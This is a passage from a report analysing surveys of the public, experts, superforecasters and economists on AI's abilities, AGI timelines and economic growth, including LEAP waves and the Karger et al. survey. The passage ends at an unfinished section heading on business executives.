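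In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens from its opt-in panel how well AI thinks compared with the average person. Thirty-three percent said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. Respondents rated AI highest on questions that need factual knowledge, where 44% called it better than people and 18% worse. For complex reasoning, 33% called it better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% called it better and 37% worse. People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three.

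YouGov's comparisons with particular groups suggest that people have only a rough idea of AI's level. More respondents said AI thinks better than the average toddler than said it thinks worse, by 45 points. The lead fell to 27 points for the average high school student and 4 for the average person, then barely changed for the average computer programmer (2 points) and the average college professor (1 point). Respondents may place AI near an educated adult, or they may see machine thinking as too different to rank against a professor's. In the same comparisons, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said so of Joe Biden, but these answers probably reflect opinions of the politicians.

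In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 adult citizens how AI compared with people who do various tasks professionally, and how it would compare in a decade. The table gives percentages for some of the tasks. "Better" includes "much better" and "somewhat better". For the last two tasks, YouGov asked only about the future.

| Task | Better now | Better in ten years | Much better in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
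| Translating languages | 42 | 57 | 29 |
| Creating software | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Conducting scientific research | 24 | 34 | 11 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Driving cars | 16 | 23 | 9 |
| Conducting therapy | 11 | 16 | 6 |
| Running a business | – | 17 | 5 |
| Making complex ethical decisions | – | 13 | 4 |

People expected progress, but few expected superintelligence by 2035. Anyone who did would have answered "much better" on nearly every item, and only 5% gave that answer for running a business. A few may have thought that no machine could count as better at ethics, however intelligent. The survey also predates the mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed some people's views of AI's ability to do scientific research.

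### Human-level AI, and how much it would matter

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a May 2024 poll by Public First in which 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Respondents expected AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans by the end of the 2040s. Forty-four percent said they hadn't known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, and 23% thought it was a good idea to try. The unaware share is probably smaller now, because the heads of those laboratories made headlines with their warnings more than two years after the poll.

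The same respondents judged AI to be closest in importance to the computer or the internet, and ranked it below the printing press and electricity. As a group, they expected AI to overtake people within about 25 years but to matter about as much as the internet. This looks like doubt that intelligence is powerful, which most polls can't detect. However, the people who expected AI to overtake humans may not be the ones who compared it to the internet, and respondents weren't asked to assume that AI had overtaken humans when they judged its importance.

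### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put more precise questions to experts and the public in roughly monthly surveys, which it calls waves. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel (LEAP) had 339 experts in its first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also had 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The project has ties to both sides of the argument about AI's power. Open Philanthropy, which was planning around transformative AI in 2016, helped fund it, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as normal technology, co-wrote the paper.

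For LEAP's public sample, the institute used CloudResearch Connect, a paid online platform, to invite about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the US population. The sample is still not a probability sample. Its members are unusually diligent and have some practice at forecasting, and the median respondent spent 29 minutes on each survey. If practice brings people closer to the experts' view, LEAP understates the difference between experts and ordinary Americans.

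The experts were also self-selected. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results. The four groups of experts also gave similar forecasts, so the panel offers little evidence that economists are more skeptical about AI than people who work at AI companies.

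Panelists give a probability for each event and three numbers for each uncertain quantity. For example, the experts' median answers for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. An expert who gives those answers sees a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. The median member of the public expected 10%.

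The institute offers prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. One well-known rule gives a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.30.

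### The Technological Richter Scale

Such a rule cannot work for the LEAP question that comes closest to measuring belief that intelligence is powerful, because the answer is a matter of judgment. Panelists use a scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* to estimate how AI's effect on society by the end of 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies.

| Level | AI is comparable to | Examples |
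| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | a technology of the month | a leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | a technology of the year | the VCR |
| 7 | a technology of the decade | credit cards, social media |
| 8 | a technology of the century | electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | a technology of the millennium | agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | an epoch-defining event | the rise of humans |

Transformative AI would be at level 9 or 10. Each panelist divides 100% among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again in wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' mean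 rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25.

On average, experts expect AI to have about as much impact as electricity, and the public expects an impact a quarter of the way from social media to electricity on the scale. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes. If each level represented ten times the impact of the one below, the 0.81-level difference would mean that experts expect about six times as much impact as the public does.

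The means don't show how likely experts think the higher levels are. A person who is certain of level 8 has the same expected level as one who gives even odds to levels 7 and 9. In wave 8, the average expert gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance that AI will be transformative by 2040. Superforecasters gave nearly the same. Murphy and colleagues had reported in 2025 that experts gave level 9 or higher a 32% chance, and the public gave it 22%.

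The question is unconditional, so people may give a low answer because they doubt either that engineers can build such AI or that intelligence is powerful.

### Expected dates for AGI

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, which helps to separate these two doubts. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

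Multiplying these numbers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%), well below the 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Even if AGI were certain to transform the world, about 15 points of that 35% would have to come from scenarios without AGI. Many experts seem to think that AI could have as large an impact as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution before it can outperform professionals in every office job. The comparison is rough because the 20% comes from median answers, while the 35% is a mean, which a few very confident experts could raise. Still, it suggests that the experts are more doubtful about when AGI will arrive than about how powerful intelligence is.

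The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues summarize the laboratory heads' public predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The public polled in 2024 also seems to expect it sooner than the experts, but the poll's wording, "a human level of intelligence", sets a much lower bar than LEAP's definition. By July 2026, 58% of YouGov's respondents thought AI could already think at least as well as the average person.

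Even experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions instead of reporting only those about tasks.

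### A question about what panelists will say

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. With moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator that can manage projects lasting several days. With rapid progress, it competes with the best human minds and can surpass them, and it finishes years of research in days, weeks or months. The launch paper originally gave the average expert's probabilities as 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

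But panelists had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

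Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 85% of panelists will recognize it if it happens and 20% will claim to see it if it doesn't. The expert should then expect about 35% of panelists to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%). titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works through similar cases and argues that many respondents probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is by mistake. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. Nobody can tell how many others did, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

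By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas it can score the result of a vote. titotal accepts this as a reason to ask some questions that way, but would also have asked for the probability directly. The error affected one of eighteen questions, and the Richter scale question doesn't have this problem.

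Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, because it includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher. Respondents might have raised their expectations because they had no lower scenario to choose. One of the researchers replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

In later waves, panelists forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow and if it were rapid. These conditional forecasts come closer than any question in the public polls to measuring whether people believe intelligence is powerful, because the answers don't depend on whether panelists think engineers will achieve that progress.

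The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The rapid scenario assumes AI that can outdo the best human minds and design cancer cures for individual patients. Ten extra years of life for a whole country would be a very large benefit. But the 16-year gain forecast under rapid progress is only three years more than the gain between 1946 and 2023, a period of the same length, which happened without such AI. Further gains may be harder than earlier ones because fewer people now die young, but the forecast is still far from a century's progress in a decade.

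Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecasts 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep the death toll high. They made this bottleneck argument even while assuming, for the sake of the question, that AI would be extremely capable.

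The difference between the two scenarios shows how much a group thinks AI's abilities matter. The public and the superforecasters predicted a smaller difference for these diseases than the experts did. This is better evidence than the Richter scale that the public believes less in the power of intelligence, though it concerns only one kind of benefit.

LEAP's public panel also expects less harm. In wave 9, in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Yet in wave 8 only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the country over twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.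 People can evidently be gloomier about AI without having a high estimate of what it can do, good or bad.

Experts also see more danger in more capable systems. The median expert forecast a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

### Forecasts of mathematical progress

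So far, LEAP's predictions about AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems, six of them unsolved at the time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. The experts' median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

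On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

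LEAP will count the forecast as fulfilled only when the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. Some panelists gave similar reasons for low forecasts, noting that at least two years must pass between publication and a prize. The question didn't require a prize, but a low forecast for 2027 was reasonable for anyone who thought it did. The delay is a weaker justification for the 20% forecast for 2030, since a solution published in 2028 could still have won a prize by then. The first proof alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, because an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, but two solved problems within fifteen months of the survey are harder to attribute to chance.

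Many panelists with low forecasts thought AI could apply known techniques but not produce the deep conceptual breakthroughs such problems need. Either AI can now produce those breakthroughs or the problems needed fewer of them than these panelists believed. Panelists with high forecasts stressed that computers can check mathematics. They also often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Navier–Stokes was the right problem, though another company published first.

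The median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Both forecasts were far too low, the public's more so. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month on the much harder fourth tier.

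Programming gave a similar result on a smaller scale. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, when earlier models had solved three between them, which makes the jump less impressive, though the forecast for 2030 was still wrong within weeks.

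Superforecasters have no clear advantage over subject experts here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions in an earlier tournament.

### Forecasts of time horizons

METR's measurements offer another test, provided the figures compared use the same success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time, and is always shorter. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a January 2026 podcast episode, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. LEAP's panelists forecast the 80% horizon,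 so comparing their forecasts with that figure would make it look as if they were predicting a decline.

When wave 8 began on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

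Panelists seem to have expected progress to continue at its pre-2024 pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the older rate, a 1.5-hour horizon would reach about 3.2 hours by the end of December, close to what all three groups predicted, while at the newer rate it would reach about 7.5 hours. These rates are for 50% horizons, and 80% horizons may not grow at exactly the same rate.

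Forecasters had a reason to be careful, because METR needs long tasks to measure a long time horizon. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones.

Wave 8 respondents also forecast when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May would pass eight hours in October 2026. They also reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, but at 50% success, which doesn't settle whether the 80% horizon has passed eight hours. If the 80% horizon keeps growing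 at anything like that pace, all three forecasts will be too late, the public's by about ten years.

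## Why economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI

Forecasters on the LEAP panel mostly underestimated how capable AI would become, but correcting that mistake would not raise economists' growth forecasts by much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to assume that by the end of 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. Even then, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 2.4% recently. Because the question assumed this level of capability, doubts about AI progress don't explain the modest forecast.

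### The survey and its scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues usually group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts". Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

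The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the 69 respondents "leading economists". This is generous, since only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and 37% had published in one of the field's top five journals. About 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent, but this changed the results little.

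Respondents read essentially the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 as LEAP's panel. In the slow scenario, for example, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI, and robots can do the full range of factory work.

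In these scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. A forecast under the rapid scenario therefore depends on both how quickly the respondent expects people to adopt such AI and how much they expect it to change the economy once adopted, so a low forecast could come from doubt about either.

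The respondents also estimated the chance that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They therefore put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, which means that on average they thought AI would probably improve a great deal.

### The forecasts

The table compares the four groups. All figures are percentages. The chances are averages, and the other figures are medians. Growth is the yearly change, after inflation, in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who work or are looking for work, now about 62%.

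| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61 | 62 | 55 | 59 |
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Growth in 2045–2049, no scenario assumed | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 80% interval for that growth | 1.0–7.0 | 2.3–9.3 | 1.0–7.0 | 2.5–7.1 |
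| Participation in 2050 after rapid progress | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |

If AI progress is rapid, the economists' 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. An 80% interval leaves a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance that the result will fall below the range and a 10% chance that it will fall above.

An extra percentage point of annual growth adds up to a lot of money, since an economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% but takes 28 at 2.5%. Economists expected 2.5% growth when no scenario was assumed, which is still higher than the two official long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues found, 1.3% and 1.6%. If AI progresses rapidly, economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in the 1930s. The researchers attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation, or about 10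 million workers, to AI.

Still, the American economy has grown this fast before without AI, averaging about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, which is above all four groups' intervals.

Economists would forecast only about one percentage point more growth if they were certain of rapid AI progress, so the low chance they give it doesn't explain why they expect only 2.5%. Their median forecasts for annual growth in the late 2040s were 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighted by the average chances they gave these scenarios (39%, 47% and 14%), the forecasts average about 2.6%. LEAP's economists, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, gave rapid progress a median chance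 of 20%, twice the first group's median, but both groups expected growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030.

The scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030, so the 2.0% forecast for slow progress is hard to interpret. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in all three scenarios. Anyone who expects this will give similar 2050 forecasts for each, however powerful they believe AI to be. The 3.5% forecast for rapid progress doesn't have this problem, because in that scenario AI has had all the listed abilities for about fifteen years by the late 2040s.

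The public expected more growth from rapid progress than the economists did, but on LEAP it expected rapid progress to save fewer lives from infectious disease than experts did. So the public doesn't always believe less in the power of intelligence than experts do. The public's and economists' forecasts of growth and participation were fairly close, so they don't explain why 57% of the public respondents supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

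### Where the disagreement lies

People can disagree about future growth because they expect AI to reach different levels of ability or because they expect the same abilities to have different effects. Suppose two forecasters both expect 4% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 60%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%, only 0.8 percentage points apart despite their strong disagreement about AI's abilities.

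Now suppose both forecasters give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If progress is rapid, one expects 4% growth and the other expects 20%. Their overall forecasts are then 2.8% and 9.2%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points.

Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement matters among real economists. They turned each economist's answers into a probability distribution and pooled the distributions. They then divided up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Part of it lies between the scenarios, because average growth is higher in one than in another. The rest lies within a scenario, because growth could still turn out high or low. Each part can be split again into the uncertainty that individual economists admit to and the disagreement between economists. For growth up to 2030, the percentages are:

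| | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a scenario | 78.7 | 16.1 |
| Between scenarios | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Most of the variance comes from uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens to the economy for a given level of AI ability. The same was true of every outcome the researchers tested. This disagreement within scenarios was largest for participation in 2050, where it made up 39.7% of the variance.

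A different number from this analysis has spread more widely. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes a claim that only 5.2% of the variance is between scenarios and that this share is due to disagreement about AI's abilities. The post doesn't name the outcome. It is probably growth up to 2030, for which the paper gives 5.1%, though the rounded parts in the table add up to 5.2%. The between-scenario share for 2030 was 3.2% for participation and 6.1% for wealth inequality. Contrary to the claim, nearly all of the 5.2% comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen, and disagreement about AI's abilities accounts for just 0.3% of the variance.

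The 0.3% is so small partly because of how little growth economists expect from AI. In the paper's method, this part of the variance equals

(average growth with rapid progress − average growth otherwise)² × variance of the chances given to rapid progress.

If rapid progress adds only about a point of growth, even large disagreements about how likely it is hardly affect growth forecasts. The paper's appendix has an invented example with much larger effects. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth instead of 2%. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth instead of 2.4%. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, compared with 3% for disagreement about its effects. So if economists came to believe that AI is powerful, their disagreements about when it will arrive would start to matter.

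For this calculation, Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as disagreeing about AI's effects. That is unfortunate, because economists disagreed more about the likelihood of slow progress than of rapid progress, and the middle half of them put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%. But their median growth forecasts up to 2030 differed by only 0.6 points between the slow and moderate scenarios, so the merger probably accounts for just one or two of the 16.1 points.

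### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham had used published forecasts to reach the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote him in order to dispute this. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the published forecasts range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over the next decade.

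The summaries in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, show how much economists' assumptions differ. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of work tasks in the United States and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of the labor cost of those tasks would cut total costs by at most about 1.2%, and Acemoglu estimates that productivity will rise by at most 0.71% over the whole decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume instead that machines will be able to do every task within twenty years, and get growth of about 18% a year. Acemoglu could reject that forecast without disputing their mathematics, because he assumes that far fewer tasks will be automated.

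Both conclusions can be right. Cunningham compared economists who had chosen their own assumptions about AI, and those assumptions explain much of the range in their forecasts, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same assumptions and still found large differences. Assuming rapid AI progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, and three quarters of the economists expected 4.5% or less. Everyone was assuming rapid progress, so these differences can't come from disagreement about how likely it is.

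Cunningham also lists an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI would add about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it did as much as electricity did for Europe in the 1920s. The median economist's forecast of 3.5% growth implies roughly the same boost from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. On LEAP's scale, this would make AI a technology of the century rather than of the millennium.

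### Adoption, bottlenecks and population

Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that adoption of AI would be slow and uneven. One wrote that the median manufacturing company took fifty years to switch to electricity. Companies have to reorganize their work around a new technology and retrain their staff, and they bear these costs long before they see the benefits.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030. It is less convincing for the late 2040s, when companies would have had well over a decade to adopt the AI described in the rapid scenario. If delay were the main obstacle, forecasts should rise steeply between the two dates, but the economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

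Economists could forecast modest growth for 2045–2049 and still expect AI to cause a boom before then. A new technology raises growth while it spreads, and once everyone has it, the economy is larger but may grow no faster than before. One economist made this point, adding that growth in 2045–2049 would be lower if most industries had finished adopting AI by 2045. Karger and colleagues asked about growth only up to 2030 and in 2045–2049, so an economist who expected a boom in the 2030s could not include it in their forecasts.

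Bottlenecks are another common reason. Some are physical, such as the years it takes to build power plants, data centers and chip factories. Others come from how people spend their money. Suppose AI raises productivity by 20% a year in half of the economy, while the other half manages 1%. At first the whole economy grows by about 10.5% a year. But the goods that AI makes become cheap, and people may spend a smaller share of their income on them. If that share falls to a tenth, growth drops to 2.9% (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1). Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why health care keeps getting more expensive while computers get cheaper.

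The Baumol effect is the best of the economists' arguments, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak or adoption being slow. It needs only some valuable work that AI doesn't do, perhaps because customers insist on a human nurse or the law requires a human judge. But growth is very fast until spending has shifted toward that work, so the economy could be several times larger by the time growth slows.

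Economists also mentioned an aging population and falling immigration. A country with fewer new workers grows more slowly, which helps explain the low forecasts for the slow-progress scenario. This argument is weak in the rapid scenario, where robots and software could replace the missing workers. Some economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

### Models of explosive growth

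Other economists think AI could break this historical pattern. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theory in 2023. Trammell also co-authored the survey by Karger and colleagues, so its designers were not all skeptics.

The theory starts from the fact that today's machines need people to run them, so a company that doubles its machines but not its staff doesn't double its output. If machines can do the staff's work too, doubling the machines doubles output. Suppose a machine costs $100 and produces $40 worth of goods a year, and its owner spends a quarter of that on new machines. Ignoring wear, the number of machines and their output then both grow by 10% a year, without being slowed by a shortage of workers.

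If the machines also do research, and their discoveries raise each machine's output to $80, growth is now 20% a year. More machines do more research, so the growth rate keeps rising. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the review, this kind of growth requires AI to automate both production and research. It could also fail if the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the number of machines, which is Thorstad's problem of diminishing returns.

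In another review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if engineers develop AI that can broadly replace human labor. They say regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want could hinder it.

Erdil also led work on GATE, a model of AI and the economy built by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in this model may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. These results depend on how much the tasks still done by humans limit the rest of production.

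A simplified calculation shows why 30% could be enough. Suppose every task is essential, and doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. If machines do 30% of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times its original level, according to the bottleneck formula from earlier in this report. But the people who used to do those tasks can move to the other 70%, which multiplies output by 1/0.7 again, so output roughly doubles in total.

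That doubling adds about 19.5% a year to growth if it takes four years, and about 3.6% if it takes twenty. An economist and a modeler at Epoch AI could therefore agree about how much AI will eventually add to output but give very different growth forecasts because they disagree about how long adoption takes. GATE assumes an idealized planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so it largely leaves out lawsuits, reluctant managers and local opposition to data centers. Cunningham notes that Erdil does not personally expect 30% annual growth in the United States over the next ten years.

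### Whether economists took the scenario literally

All of this assumes that economists imagined the AI in the rapid scenario, and some of their other answers make that doubtful. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper at no greater cost. Yet the median economist expected about 20% of the labor force to have white-collar jobs in 2050, the same as today. They also expected 6% unemployment and generative AI to assist with only 62% of work hours. Someone could give these answers because they believe companies adopt new technology extremely slowly, or because they were picturing a better version of today's chatbots.

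In their written explanations, according to Karger and colleagues, economists who departed from the scenario mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, which may help explain their modest growth forecasts. But economists did expect blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% of the labor force to 8% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and only to 11% with no scenario assumed, so they can't have ignored robotics altogether. The researchers also say that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey's web page displayed them prominently.

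Some respondents clearly took the scenario literally. One economist described the best case for 2050 as "material utopia for all" and entered growth of 20%. The same economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe and so entered −100%, meaning an end to human economic activity, as the low end of the range. A superforecaster who put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI arrives also entered −100% as the low end.

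For these two people, the low end of the range reflects a belief that AI is both powerful and dangerous. GDP is a poor measure of AI's power in other ways too. It would miss much of the benefit of a free AI doctor, and it could fall if people became rich enough to stop working. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the respondents who expected the most growth doubted that GDP would still be a meaningful measure if that growth occurred.

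In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, Cunningham admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything that humans can. Cunningham now thinks that this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. This is one person's experience, but if a specialist can go two years without imagining such a world, economists who mostly study other subjects may not have done so in eight hours.

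Differences in how economists read the scenarios would also support Cunningham's earlier conclusion. If one economist read "rapid progress" as a machine that can do nearly any job, and another read it as very good office software, their disagreement was about the AI, but the variance calculation would wrongly count it as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because the written explanations show that people read the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

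A follow-up survey could test this by breaking the forecast into steps. Economists would first estimate what share of today's work the AI in the scenario could do, then what share companies would give it by 2050, and then how fast the economy would grow. An economist who answered 90%, 80% and 3.5% would have to explain why automating that much work didn't raise growth further. One who answered 90%, 15% and 3.5% would be expressing more doubt about how companies and governments will respond to AI than about the power of intelligence.

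## What business executives expect from AI

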